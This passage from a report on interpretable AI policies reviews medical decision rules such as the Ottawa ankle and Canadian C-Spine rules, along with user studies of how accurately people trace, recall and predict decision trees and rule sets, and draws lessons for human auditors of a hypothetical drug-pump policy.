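As a tree, this rule has four conditions, a depth of 4 and five leaves, like the pump's policy, but it is much easier to describe. A patient gets an X-ray if the outer bone is tender, the inner bone is tender, or the patient was unable to bear weight both right after the injury and at the examination. Otherwise, the patient doesn't get one. That is a single formula with four mentions of conditions, whereas the pump's policy needs separate formulas for stopping, holding and raising the dose, with 11 mentions in total. Two policies with the same number of leaves can therefore differ this much in how hard they are to understand.

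The number of conditions also varies by source. *Diagnostic accuracy of the Ottawa ankle rule to exclude fractures* lists three criteria. Queen's University's *Ottawa Ankle Rules* lists one fact from the patient's history and four tender places, because it includes the companion rule for the midfoot. Yazdani and colleagues recorded eight clinical variables for the same pair of rules.

The first version of the ankle rule had one more condition, an age of 55 or over. It caught all 70 ankle fractures in the 1992 study, so its sensitivity, the share of fractures it catches, was 100%. Its specificity, the share of patients without a fracture whom it clears, was 40.1%. The rule would have cleared about 248 of the 619 ankles without a significant fracture, reducing the number of ankles X-rayed by 36%, from 689 to about 441.

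The 1993 study then tested the original rules on 1,032 new patients. The rules caught all 121 ankle fractures and 48 of 49 midfoot fractures. The researchers used data from these patients to refine the rules, starting from 20 findings, and tested the refined rules on another 453 patients. These rules caught all 50 ankle fractures and all 19 midfoot fractures.

A perfect record on 50 fractures is weaker evidence than it sounds. If a rule catches all n fractures in a test, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity has a lower limit of

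0.025^(1/n)

This gives 97% for 121 fractures and 93% for 50, the same limits the study reports. A rule that misses 7% of fractures in the long run could, with luck, catch 50 in a row. Cowley and colleagues cite a recommendation that a test on new patients include at least 100 cases of the outcome, and preferably 200.

Later tests mostly support the rule. Yazdani and colleagues tried the ankle and midfoot rules on 200 patients in Tehran. The rules detected all 37 fractures and correctly ruled out a fracture in 66 of the other 163 patients. *Accuracy of Ottawa ankle rules to exclude fractures* (2003), which pooled 27 studies with 15,581 patients, found a sensitivity of almost 100%. Beckenkamp, Lin and colleagues (2017) reviewed 66 studies in *Diagnostic accuracy of the Ottawa Ankle and Midfoot Rules* and put the ankle rule's sensitivity at 99.4% and its specificity at 35.3%, though studies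 with a low risk of bias gave lower figures.

*Diagnostic accuracy of the Ottawa ankle rule to exclude fractures* (2022) reports a sensitivity of only 91% and a specificity of only 25% in adults, but two of its 16 data sets contain 113 of the 130 missed fractures. In the other 14, the rule caught 991 of 1,008 fractures, or 98.3%. A single American data set also accounts for much of the low specificity, because the rule cleared only 50 of its 2,231 patients without a fracture. Without that data set, the overall specificity rises to about 37%. The rule therefore has a good record, but its results can vary considerably with the patients and with how researchers collect the data.

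### A longer rule against a shorter one

Doctors use the Canadian C-Spine Rule to decide whether an alert trauma patient needs an X-ray of the neck. *The Canadian C-Spine Rule for Radiography in Alert and Stable Trauma Patients* arranges it as three questions:

1. Is there a high-risk factor, namely an age of 65 or over, a dangerous type of accident, or tingling in the arms or legs? If so, X-ray.
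2. Is there a low-risk factor, namely a simple rear-end collision, sitting up in the emergency department, having walked at any time since the injury, delayed neck pain, or no tenderness along the midline of the neck? If not, X-ray.
3. Can the patient turn the neck 45 degrees to the left and right? If not, X-ray. If so, do not.

The three questions contain nine conditions, which can combine in 512 ways, and the rule clears the patient in 31 of them. A tree that tested one condition at a time would have a depth of 9 and 14 leaves, because it would have to repeat the neck-turning test after each low-risk factor. Grouping the conditions into "any high-risk factor" and "any low-risk factor" avoids this repetition. The neck-turning test comes last for safety. Starting with it would lead to the same decisions about X-rays, but doctors might then ask patients with broken necks to turn their heads.

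NEXUS, a rival rule from the United States, has five conditions that a doctor can check in any order. A patient can skip the X-ray only if there is no midline tenderness, no intoxication, no loss of alertness, no sign of nerve damage and no painful injury elsewhere that could distract from neck pain. The rule has six leaves when written as a decision tree.

*The Canadian C-Spine Rule versus the NEXUS Low-Risk Criteria* (2003) compared the two rules in about 8,300 patients, of whom 169 had an important neck injury. According to AAFP's *Tips from Other Journals*, a digest for family physicians, the C-Spine rule had a sensitivity of 99.4% and a specificity of 45.1%, compared with 90.7% and 36.8% for NEXUS. It would have missed one patient with an important injury, and NEXUS would have missed 16. The C-Spine rule, the longer of the two, was better on both measures, but Stiell's group both developed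 it and ran the comparison.

The main results exclude 845 patients (10.2%) because their physicians declined to have them turn their necks, which left the outcome of the C-Spine rule unknown for them. People can understand a step in a rule and still refuse to carry it out. If all of these patients had gone for an X-ray, the rule's specificity would have been 40.4% and its sensitivity would have stayed at 99.4%. If none had, its sensitivity would have been 95.3%, with eight missed injuries instead of one. The first assumption is more realistic, because a physician who is afraid to move a patient's neck would probably order the X-ray.

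The table shows the size and accuracy of these rules. Size is the number of facts the doctor has to establish, not counting the conditions that decide whether the rule applies.

| Rule | Conditions | Leaves as a tree | Test | Sample | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa ankle, first version | 5 | 6 | Derivation, 1992 | 689 patients | 100% | 40.1% |
| Ottawa ankle, current version | 4 | 5 | Yazdani and colleagues | 142 patients | 100% | 40.5% |
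| Ottawa midfoot, current version | 4 | 5 | Yazdani and colleagues | 37 patients | 100% | 56.0% |
| Canadian C-Spine | 9 | 14 | Derivation, 2001 | 8,924 patients | 100% | 42.5% |
| Canadian C-Spine | 9 | 14 | Comparison, 2003 | About 7,400 patients | 99.4% | 45.1% |
| NEXUS | 5 | 6 | Comparison, 2003 | About 7,400 patients | 90.7% | 36.8% |

Other well-known tools are about as short. The HEART score for chest pain has five items: the patient's history, an electrocardiogram, age, risk factors and a blood test for troponin. The Centor score also has five, and the rule for nausea after surgery has four.

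### Short rules that failed

A short rule can also be wrong. In *Clinical decision rules are ruining medicine* (2023), Morgenstern, a physician who thinks most such rules do little good, describes the decline of the San Francisco Syncope Rule, which identifies patients at risk of a serious problem after fainting. Its early studies found a sensitivity of 96% to 98%. Three outside tests found closer to 90%, and a fourth found only 74%. These figures may overstate how useful the rule is. In one test it caught 89% of serious problems, but most of those problems had become obvious while the patient was still in the emergency department. It caught 69% of the problems that appeared later, which were the ones doctors needed the rule to predict.

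Reading the rule closely would probably not have exposed this fault. Cowley and colleagues give several reasons why accuracy drops in new patients, including overfitting, missing predictors, different ways of measuring the same finding and a different mix of patients, none of which is visible in the text of a rule. An auditor who understands every line of an AI policy still needs to see how it performs in situations its developers did not use.

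Most medical decision rules are never tested to see whether they improve care. Cowley and colleagues cite a review of 101 rules for children, of which 17% had undergone narrow validation, in a setting like the original one, and 8% had undergone broad validation. Nobody had tested whether any of the 101 improved care. Of 434 rules for primary care, 12 had been tested for this.

Even a valid rule may fail to change practice. Morgenstern describes a trial of the Canadian CT Head Rule, which was meant to reduce brain scans. The share of patients scanned rose from 63% to 76% in the six emergency departments that introduced the rule, and from 68% to 74% in six comparison departments. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The ankle rule did better. *Multicentre trial to introduce the Ottawa ankle rules for use of radiography* concluded that it led to few missed fractures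 and negligible patient dissatisfaction, and that wide use would save a great deal of money.

The savings per patient can be tiny, however, which is another reason to keep a rule short. Yazdani and colleagues estimated that their hospital saw 5,100 ankle injuries a year and could save a little over $10,000 by avoiding a third of the X-rays. That is about two dollars per injury. A doctor can't spend much time on a rule that saves two dollars, whereas a company might reasonably spend weeks auditing a policy that runs a steel mill.

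Ease of use also helps a rule spread. Yazdani and colleagues credit much of the ankle rule's success to how simple it is to apply and memorize, although doctors who remember a rule may not follow it. *Methodologic Standards for the Development of Clinical Decision Rules in Emergency Medicine* warns that publishing a rule is unlikely to change practice by itself, so its developers need an active plan to get it used.

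### Conditions that hide a judgment

The Wells score estimates how likely a patient is to have a blood clot in the lung. One of its items asks the doctor to weigh the whole case and judge whether a clot is the most likely diagnosis, though it is written as a single condition. Morgenstern says that the result almost always depends on this item, and that doctors usually settle it by considering risk factors the score already lists separately. The same fact can then count twice, as its own item and as part of the doctor's judgment.

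Other short rules have similar items. The HEART score rates a patient's history as slightly, moderately or highly suspicious. NEXUS depends on whether another injury is distracting, but Wiki Journal Club's *National Emergency X-Radiography Utilization Study* notes that the original study did not formally define a distracting injury. Carmelli and colleagues report poor agreement between doctors even on the NEXUS items, which seem fairly objective.

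An AI policy can hide far more in one condition. Suppose an engineer replaced the pump's oxygen test with "if the patient is deteriorating" and used a neural network to determine whether this was true. The policy would still have five rules and four conditions, and an auditor could trace any decision once they had the network's output. But the auditor could not work out that output from the written policy, and so could not predict when the pump would stop. Counting conditions is therefore useful only if the auditor can check each one.

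Several short rules can also add up to a large policy. Carmelli and colleagues count six rules for head injuries, each with its own predictors and recommended actions, and warn that doctors mix up items from different rules. Some doctors deliberately combine rules, such as NEXUS and the C-Spine rule, into a longer one that nobody has validated.

### Whether four to nine conditions is a human limit

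Short decision rules in medicine seldom beat a doctor's unaided judgment, which draws on many more facts. If people could not handle more than about nine conditions, as the length of these rules might suggest, a good short rule should usually do better than judgment. Morgenstern cites a review of 131 studies of decision aids, only 15 of which compared the aid with judgment. Judgment did better in 29% of comparisons and the aid in 10%. In another review, which covered 31 studies of 25 rules, no rule beat judgment on both sensitivity and specificity.

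According to Morgenstern, developers often start with the facts experienced doctors consider and then discard some, so the rule contains only part of what the doctors know. A rule can still help by making sure nobody forgets an important fact. In a study of 80 children with ankle injuries, the ankle rule caught every fracture, while doctors using their own judgment caught 64%. But the rule correctly cleared only 30% of the children without fractures, while the doctors cleared 76%.

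This evidence weakens the case for a limit of nine but doesn't settle the question, because judging a patient well is different from understanding a written policy. A doctor may recognize a broken ankle without being able to list the signs, but an auditor who approves a policy must be able to say what it will do.

The record also leaves out most long rules. Cowley and colleagues advise developers to consider a calculator if a rule is complex. A doctor who uses one enters the patient's details and reads off a probability without tracing the steps. As a result, the rules that doctors work through by hand are mostly ones that developers had already made short.

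In the C-Spine comparison, physicians applied nine conditions, grouped into three questions, to thousands of patients, so people can trace a well-organized rule of at least that size. None of these studies tested physicians on a version with 20 or 50 conditions to find where they would start to make mistakes.

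## Testing whether people can work out a single decision

Computer scientists have given people rule-based models of several sizes and recorded how often and how quickly they work out the answer. The medical studies lack this kind of experiment.

In a typical test, the participant sees the whole policy and one case together and says what action the policy gives. For the hypothetical pump, the screen would show the five rules and a patient with a breathing rate of 12, no recent rise, a pain score of 4 and oxygen at 88%. The correct answer is "stop", by rule 4. The computer records the answer and response time, and the participant rates how confident they felt or how hard the question was, usually from 1 to 5. The experimenter then repeats this with other cases and with larger or smaller policies.

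The choice of cases can determine the result. Rule 1 settles half of the pump's 16 situations, so if the experimenter drew cases evenly from all 16, half the questions would test only whether people can compare a breathing rate with 10.

Guessing also inflates the score. If a question has k possible answers, and people who can't work it out pick one at random, then the share of people who did work it out is

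(p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

where p is the share of correct answers. A score of 80% would mean that 70% of people had worked out the pump's action, because the pump has three actions. On a yes-or-no question, the same score would mean only 60%.

People may also answer from what they already know. In a pilot for *Visualizing Rule Sets*, participants predicted diabetes risk by intuition and paid little attention to the rules. The researchers then replaced diabetes with a made-up disease and renamed the inputs after minerals, such as calcium and zinc.

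### More rules take more time

*Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports six experiments about fictional aliens, three on their meals and three on their medicines. The researchers recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and assigned 150 to each experiment. In each set of three, one experiment varied the size of the rule set, another the number of intermediate concepts, and the third how often the conditions that mattered for the question appeared in the rules.

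The rule sets in the size experiments had 2, 5 or 10 lines, but each line took more work to follow than a line of the pump's policy. In one example from Lage and colleagues, an alien who is calm, or who is nodding while it is sunny, wants either spices or vegetables with grains. To choose a meal, the participant also had to look up which foods count as grains. The output in each line had either two or five terms.

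The table gives the estimated effect of each change on the time people took to answer correctly. The p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least that large if the change made no real difference.

| Change to the rule set | Medicines | Meals |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.17 seconds (p < 0.0001) | +1.01 seconds (p = 0.003) |
| One more term in each output | +2.35 seconds (p < 0.0001) | +1.57 seconds (p = 0.04) |
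| One more intermediate concept | +6.04 seconds (p < 0.0001) | +5.88 seconds (p < 0.0001) |
| Concepts written out in the rules instead of named | −13.00 seconds (p < 0.0001) | −7.93 seconds (p = 0.0005) |
| One more repetition of the relevant conditions | +1.90 seconds (p = 0.25) | +0.88 seconds (p = 0.46) |

The article's text contradicts these figures, describing the effects of lines and output terms on time as significant only for meals. Lage and colleagues correct for the number of tests they ran, and their full table contains 66, so a p-value must be below about 0.0008 (0.05 divided by 66) to be significant. Both effects meet this threshold only for medicines. The text probably swaps medicines and meals, because it reverses them in three other places.

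By these estimates, people needed eight or nine seconds more for ten lines than for two. That is a small increase for a rule set five times as long, but people could skip most of the extra lines. They could not skip the intermediate concepts, because Lage and colleagues designed each question so that the answer depended on all of them. Response time therefore rises by roughly one second for each line the reader can skip and six seconds for each concept the reader has to work out.

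Naming the concepts made people slower. Lage and colleagues had expected several short lines to be easier than a few long ones, but they suggest that separate definitions may have made the rules harder to scan. The name "ready for a change" could slow down a new auditor of the pump in the same way. However, names had little chance to help in this experiment, because each named concept appeared in the rules only twice and participants had no time to get used to it.

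Lage and colleagues hand-wrote a single rule set for each combination of sizes. If the ten-line set was hard to follow for some other reason, that difficulty would look like an effect of length. The close agreement between the medicine and meal experiments doesn't remove this doubt, because both used rule sets with the same logical structure.

### How often people get it wrong

The number of lines, concepts or repetitions had no significant effect on accuracy in either subject. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to put accuracy before speed. A person who finds a rule set difficult can take longer and still get the answer right. These instructions are reasonable for the test because an auditor would normally work under the same ones.

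The screening of participants is a more serious limitation. Everyone began with three practice questions, and anyone who made a mistake got three more. Lage and colleagues analyzed only the people who answered all three questions in either set correctly, and also dropped six who spent more than five minutes on a single question. That left 367 of the 900 recruits, or 41%. Some of the others were probably rushing to collect the $3 payment, but some may have tried and failed, because the researchers designed the tasks with experts in mind. The results therefore describe people who could already read small rule sets.

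Slack and colleagues screened participants much more lightly. They paid 1,000 people to work through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, and kept the 930 who solved a simple addition problem and said they had made a full effort. The inputs were named with letters so that nobody could rely on outside knowledge, and the answer was always yes or no. Of these 930, 717 (77%) gave the right answer for the tree. If those who could not trace it guessed, and half of them guessed right, then about 54% of the 930 worked out the answer.

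Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with models that need more than 100 operations, but this figure comes from their largest neural networks. Some participants spent more than half an hour on a single network. A path with d tests in a decision tree takes 3d + 2 operations, so it would need 33 tests to pass 100, and a balanced tree of that depth would have more than eight billion leaves. The researchers did not give people a tree with a similar number of operations, so they could not tell whether the number of operations or the type of model caused the trouble. A limit of 100 operations is therefore not a useful guide to the size of a rule-based policy.

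Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues got much better results in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (2016). They showed 69 people trees that sort animals into seven classes, such as mammals and insects, using facts like whether the animal has a backbone or lays eggs. Participants traced 97.6% of the cases correctly and took about 18 seconds on average. Experts in data mining (finding patterns in data by computer) got 99% right, and students made about three times as many mistakes as the experts.

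The respondents were researchers, university staff and students in computing, and many of them had used decision trees before. They had to answer a test question correctly before they could start a task. After each task, they saw how their performance compared with that of the best, average and worst respondents, which turned the survey into a competition. They also knew the subject, so someone who read that an animal has hair and gives milk could answer "mammal" without looking at the tree. Differences in tree size might also explain part of the gap between 77% and 97.6%, but Slack and colleagues do not say how large their trees were.

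A trained reader's 97.6% accuracy is the more relevant figure for an audit, though it may be too high for an unfamiliar subject. Even at that rate, someone who traces 100 cases should expect to make two or three mistakes and, if mistakes are independent, has about a 9% chance of making none. An auditor who finds one surprising action in a log of hundreds should trace it again before concluding that the policy is at fault.

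### The length of the path and the size of the tree

Larger trees usually have longer paths, so an experimenter who compares a small tree with a large one can't tell whether size or path length makes tracing harder. Piltaver and colleagues separated the two by asking about shallow and deep leaves in the same tree. Their trees had 3 to 11 leaves and depths of 2 to 7, with two to four branches at each test.

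The depth of the leaf containing the answer mattered most. When the researchers kept the number of leaves and branches fixed and moved the answer one level deeper, people took significantly longer in 13 of 18 comparisons and rated the question significantly harder in 16, but their accuracy hardly changed. Adding leaves also slowed people down, but only on nontrivial questions, and the rest of the tree made little difference if a case ended near the top.

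The pump's rule list works the same way. For a patient with a breathing rate of 8, a nurse can work out the pump's decision by checking one condition, even if the list had 500 more rules after it. For a patient with normal breathing and mild pain, the nurse might have to go through all 500.

The same respondents judged trees differently when they rated them as a whole. Across 11 trees, the average difficulty rating correlated at 0.97 with the number of leaves but only 0.57 with depth. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise together in a straight line.) More than 90% of respondents found a tree with 4 leaves easier to understand than one with 10. This fits Lipton's distinction between following one decision and taking in the whole model, so a good score on tracing doesn't show that people understand the policy as a whole.

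One task did require people to scan most or all of the tree. Piltaver and colleagues asked them to find a property that is rare within a class. For example, most birds in the data can fly, and a few are in a separate leaf because they can't. Only 72.8% of the answers were correct, even though the trees had no more than 11 leaves. Experts got 89% right and students 64%. Because people had to scan so much of the tree, the number of leaves mattered more relative to depth than it did in tracing.

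An auditor looking for odd exceptions in a policy has a similar job, but may not know which action to look at or whether an exception exists. The 72.8% is therefore probably an optimistic estimate for that job.

### What-if questions

In the size experiments of Lage and colleagues, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer on what-if questions than on tracing and rated them about one point harder on the five-point scale. Their odds of answering correctly were also 76% lower for medicines and 82% lower for meals. If people traced 95% of cases correctly, they would therefore answer about 82% of what-if questions correctly for medicines and 78% for meals.

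The questions were harder partly because each one contained two cases. For example, a participant might have to check a recommendation for a hoarse alien and then for an anxious one. But someone who traces each case with 95% accuracy would get both right about 90% of the time, so the second case probably accounts for only part of the difference.

Slack and colleagues asked participants to work out the answer for one case and then for a slightly changed one. With trees, participants did almost equally well on both. The change altered the correct answer half the time, so people could not do well on the second case just by repeating their first answer.

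| Model | Traced the case correctly | Answered the what-if question correctly | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 of 930 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

Random guessing would get each question right 50% of the time and both right 25% of the time. People did not do measurably better than guessing on the what-if question about the neural network. With a tree, they only had to trace a second case to answer the what-if question, and they had just practiced tracing one.

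The two experiments used the term "what-if" for different questions, and an auditor can choose the easier one. Asking "What does the pump do now?" about each version of a case and then comparing the answers is probably better than asking someone to judge in one step what effect a change has. The results don't prove this, because the experiments also differed in their models and participants.

What-if questions can also start from the action and work back to the facts. Piltaver and colleagues asked people which facts about an animal would have to change, which would have to stay the same and which didn't matter for the tree to put it in a different class. People answered 87.7% of these questions correctly, compared with 97.6% of tracing questions. Experts got 96% right and students 83%. Answers took 27 seconds on average, including some time for extra mouse clicks.

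For example, suppose a patient has a breathing rate of 14, a pain score of 8, oxygen at 86% and a recent rise in dose. The pump holds the dose, and the auditor is asked what would have to be true for the pump to raise it. The dose must not have risen in the last 15 minutes, breathing must stay at 10 or more and pain must stay above 6. Oxygen is irrelevant, which exposes the dangerous gap in rule 3. An auditor who only traced the rules from this patient's readings to the decision could miss the gap, because "hold" looks harmless.

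### Tables, columns and names

The same rules can be easier or harder to use depending on their format. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared decision tables, decision trees, ordinary if-then rules and oblique rules, whose conditions combine several inputs in one formula. People were more accurate, faster and more confident with tables than with any other format, and most preferred them. According to *Visualizing Rule Sets*, the experiment covered seven levels of size, and people tended to take longer on the more complex tasks.

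Piltaver and colleagues point out that all the participants were business students who had never used any of the formats, and that the models had only two possible answers. A full table also doubles in size with each new yes-or-no condition, so an advantage on small problems may not carry over to larger ones.

Other comparisons reached different conclusions. *Visualizing Rule Sets* describes one in which people followed investment strategies better with trees than with tables, and another in which if-then-else text worked better than either when people had to find the conditions that lead to a given action. Lage and colleagues cite an experiment in which people described parts of a model faster and more accurately from a rule set than from a rule list. The best format seems to depend on the question. For example, the order of a rule list helps people trace a case from the top but makes it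 harder to tell what a single rule does.

Layout matters within a format too. *Visualizing Rule Sets* found that, in the experiment with 18 rules, separate columns saved about 19 seconds on one type of question and 7 to 11 seconds on a second type, which asked what the rules for a given outcome had in common. People were also slightly more confident with columns on the first type. Replacing words such as "high" with small graphics changed answer times by less than a second on the first type and by up to about four seconds on the second.

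Those 19 seconds are about as much time as 16 to 19 extra lines added in the alien experiments. The tasks were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an engineer should try a better layout before deleting rules the policy needs.

Respondents in the animal survey also compared pairs of trees on a scale from −3 to 3, where 3 meant that one tree was much more comprehensible than the other. Piltaver and colleagues report these average preferences:

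| Preferred version | Alternative | Average preference |
|---|---|---|
| Diagram | Plain text | 2.31 |
| 4 leaves | 10 leaves | 1.92 |
| Meaningful names for inputs and classes | Meaningless names | 1.54 |
| Shallow branches always on the left | Random order | 0.56 |

On this scale, drawing the tree mattered more than cutting it from 10 leaves to 4. But these are opinions, not test scores, and answering dozens of earlier questions using the diagrams had probably made the respondents more comfortable with them.

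Piltaver and colleagues also found that people checking a statement against a decision tree were slower and less accurate when the statement was negated. Negation had a larger effect than a deeper leaf, more leaves or more branches. A rule that begins "unless the dose did not rise" is therefore worth rewriting, even if the new version is longer.

### Tests on control policies

Most of these experiments used models that classify something once, such as an animal. Experiments with policies that control a system have been less informative.

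In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020) gave 15 people three policies for balancing a pole on a cart: a decision tree, a rule list and a simplified neural network. For each policy, the participants predicted the action in five situations. They were significantly faster with the tree and the list than with the network, and rated both as easier to interpret and use. When they saw the full network afterwards, they said they would have given up on it. The tree and the list were working policies, and the tree performed almost as well as the best networks. Silva and colleagues report only times and ratings, not how often the predictions were correct.

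A policy can take forms other than rules or a diagram. In *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2022) compared trees, programs and descriptions in ordinary language as explanations of learned policies. They concluded that users need both trees and language, because what helps one person may not help another. The policies came from small tasks, such as deciding where a taxi should wait for passengers. The researchers also asked people to write their own policies in a blank tree with 15 boxes, which has room for at most eight leaves.

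In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) asked 50 people to infer a tree's action in four situations. The tree was distilled from a network that plays the video game Ms. Pac-Man. The paper charts the answers, times and trust ratings but does not state an overall accuracy.

The paper's printed questions also don't match its printed tree. The tree first tests feature 13, but the questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12. The missing values probably aren't zeros, because one question lists a zero explicitly. Most of the listed values are in the thousands, while the thresholds in the paper's worked example run from 0.81 to 20.08. Perhaps the questions belong to an earlier version of the tree. As printed, they don't give enough information for anyone to get past the first test, so the experiment is weak evidence that people can follow such a policy.

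Even a perfect score on that tree would have been hard to interpret. Qian and colleagues cut the drawing off at a depth of three to keep it legible, but the full tree was the one that matched the network's score in the game. Someone who traces the drawing correctly may therefore get a different action from the one the full tree would take. In addition, the tree's inputs are 16 numbers that a neural network extracts from the screen. The researchers acknowledge that these numbers have no explicit meaning, so a participant can compare feature 13 with 0.81 without knowing whether it has anything to do with a ghost.

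Silva et al. and Qian et al. asked people about single decisions in isolation, but each of the pump's decisions affects later ones. If the pump raises the dose, rule 2 will usually hold it for the next 15 minutes. An auditor who wants to know what happens over an hour has to trace a series of decisions and work out the patient's condition between them, and one mistake can make every later step wrong.

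### The largest sizes tested

The table compares the largest models in the experiments that tested people on rules or trees and gave some measure of accuracy.

| Experiment | Largest model | People analyzed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lage and colleagues, size experiments | 10 rules | 128 | No significant change from 2 to 10 rules |
| Slack and colleagues | Not stated | 930 | 77% on tracing, falling as operations rose |
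| Piltaver and colleagues | 11 leaves, depth 7 | 69 | 97.6% on tracing |
| *Visualizing Rule Sets* | 18 rules, up to 3 conditions each | 303 | Close to 100% on predictions |

The set of 18 rules is the largest here, but its questions did not ask for a single decision. A typical one asked for the most common prediction among all the rules that could apply to a person with high calcium. Participants had to find several rules and compare their outcomes, which is arguably harder than tracing one case. They made almost no errors after watching a four-minute video and passing two short tests, which suggests that people with a little training can still work with 18 short rules.

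Trained policies are often larger than anything in the table. The SYMPOL trees, with about 50 nodes, have around 25 leaves, and Ringer and Tokic let their trees grow to 1,024. Piltaver and colleagues kept their trees small so the text would stay readable, and argued that people rarely use large trees. That may be true of trees people choose to read, but an auditor has to deal with whatever tree the training program produced.

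Real policies can have many more leaves than the trees in these experiments, but the paths a reader has to trace need not be much longer. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves has paths of ten tests, only three more than the deepest tree in the animal survey. If the time per test stays about the same, a trained reader should be able to trace a case through it in well under a minute, provided they can find the next branch on the screen or page. None of these experiments found a size at which trained readers could no longer trace a decision.

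This estimate depends heavily on how balanced the tree is. In the most lopsided tree with 1,024 leaves, the longest path has 1,023 tests, and no experiment has used a path nearly that long. Before relying on these results, an auditor should check the length of the paths the system actually follows.

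## Testing whether people can recall a policy, predict changes and find faults

Tracing is the easiest job in an audit because someone else has already chosen the case and the rules determine the answer. An auditor who traces one patient through the pump's policy can stop on reaching an action. Recalling the policy means doing the same without looking at the rules. To predict a change, the auditor has to work out which facts matter as well as which action they lead to. To find a fault, the auditor also has to choose the cases, judge each action against what the pump ought to do, and decide when to stop looking. Even after checking a hundred patients whom the pump treats well, the auditor can't rule out a fault, because harm to a single other patient would prove the policy faulty.

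### Recalling a tree without the page

A nurse supervising the pump can't look up a rule each time the dose changes. Even an auditor with the full text has to remember one rule while comparing it with another many pages away.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues measured how much worse people predict a neural network's answers when they can no longer see an explanation of it. They trained one network to grade wines and another to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, each from six inputs, and fitted small decision trees to the networks. Each of 340 people then made 40 predictions of a network's answer. The participants assigned to trees could see the tree on the screen in only some of the trials.

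The two possible answers were equally common, so guessing would score 50%. The experimenters also chose the cases so that the tree agreed with the network on 90% of them. Someone who followed the tree perfectly would therefore score 90%, not 100%. If people's mistakes had nothing to do with the tree's, then

score = 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q)

where q is the share of answers that match the tree. Some of those matches are lucky guesses, which the last column of the table removes.

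| | Correct predictions of the network | Answers matching the tree (estimate) | Answers worked out from the tree (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms, tree in view | 78.7% | 86% | 72% |
| Wine, tree in view | 74.8% | 81% | 62% |
| Either subject, from memory | 63.9% | 67% | 35% |

By this estimate, people worked out about two-thirds of the answers with the tree in view and one-third without it. Even the one-third may be too high, because participants learned the network's answer after every trial and could have picked up some patterns from the cases themselves. Another 300 recruits, almost half of the total, did not take part because they had failed the comprehension questions.

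A second group learned the weights of a logistic regression instead of a tree. On mushrooms, with everything in view, this group did worse than the tree group (65.6% against 78.7%). But hiding the weights made no significant difference, and on wine the weights group did better from memory, with 72.3%. Someone who forgets the exact weights may still remember which way more alcohol pushes the answer, which is more useful than a half-remembered threshold. In a preliminary study, 24 students thought aloud as they worked, and one compared a value with 0.56 when the right threshold was 0.72. A mistake like this can put the reader on the wrong branch of the tree, where every later test is irrelevant.

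Bin Rawshan and colleagues built a model of this process in which a person stores a tree as separate facts. To follow a path of d tests from memory, the person has to retrieve 3d + 1 facts: the input, the threshold and where the chosen branch leads for each test, plus the answer at the leaf. A path of three tests takes 10 facts, and a path of ten tests takes 31. If the person recalled each fact 95% of the time, independently of the others, they would recall the whole three-test path about 60% of the time and the whole ten-test path about 20% of the time.

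The model also predicts which facts people forget first. It gives each fact an activation

A = ln(Σ 1/√t) − m + noise

where the sum covers every earlier use of the fact, t is the time since that use, and m is the number of mismatches between the fact and what the person is trying to recall. The fact comes back only if A exceeds a threshold, which varies from person to person. In a balanced tree, evenly spread cases all use the first test, but only a quarter of them use any one test on the third level. That lowers A by about ln 4, or 1.4, which is more than the penalty for one mismatch. People should therefore forget rarely used branches first, and in a policy like the pump's those may be the dangerous ones. The model matched participants' average accuracy closely, but only after the researchers had tuned it to each participant's answers, and they did not test the prediction about rare branches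 separately.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between trees of depth 2 and depth 3. This is weak evidence that size doesn't matter, because the shallower trees had at most four leaves and the deeper ones at most eight. The experiment also split people across 12 combinations of subject, format and size, an average of only 28 in each.

The shape of a tree may matter as well as its size. Chng's *Comparing Human Use of Fast & Frugal Tree with Machine-Learning Tree* reports preliminary results from an experiment in which people learned a tree for evaluating cars and then used it from memory. One group learned a fast-and-frugal tree, in which at least one outcome of every test leads straight to an answer, as in the pump's tree. The other group learned a tree produced by C4.5, a standard program for growing decision trees. The fast-and-frugal tree seemed easier to use, even when both trees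 had the same number of inputs. People who succeeded with the C4.5 tree had mentally pruned it to resemble a fast-and-frugal one. An auditor who did the same would be checking a different policy from the written one.

### Changing the outcome

Bin Rawshan and colleagues also set a more open task than the what-if questions about aliens, asking participants to change one input so that the network's answer flipped. On wine, people who had learned the tree succeeded in 26.8% of attempts, compared with 43.6% for those who had learned weights. On mushrooms, the format made no significant difference.

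The wine tree probably caused some of these failures. Its thresholds did not exactly match the points where the network's answer changed, and people who had learned the tree made more cautious changes, probably because they were aiming for the thresholds they remembered. In simulations of the task, larger changes succeeded more often. The 90% agreement between tree and network also applied only to the cases the experimenters chose, not to the altered cases participants created.

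The same thing could happen with the pump. Suppose a neural network controls it and stops the dose when oxygen falls below 87%, while the auditor has a tree with a threshold of 90%. If a patient reaches the oxygen test with a reading of 89%, an auditor who reads the tree correctly would conclude that the pump stops the dose, but the network would continue it.

Some students in the preliminary study also said they repeated an earlier change, such as adding alcohol, without checking whether it suited the new case. The researchers estimate from their model that the tree group used this shortcut in about 43% of attempts. It was quick but had the lowest success rate of any strategy.

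An auditor who can read the policy the system actually runs should do much better than 26.8%. In the animal survey, where the tree was the model itself rather than an imitation of one, people answered 87.7% of comparable questions correctly.

### Deciding whether a policy always works

An auditor who approves a policy claims that it is safe in every situation it covers. Two experiments from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tested whether people can judge such a claim.

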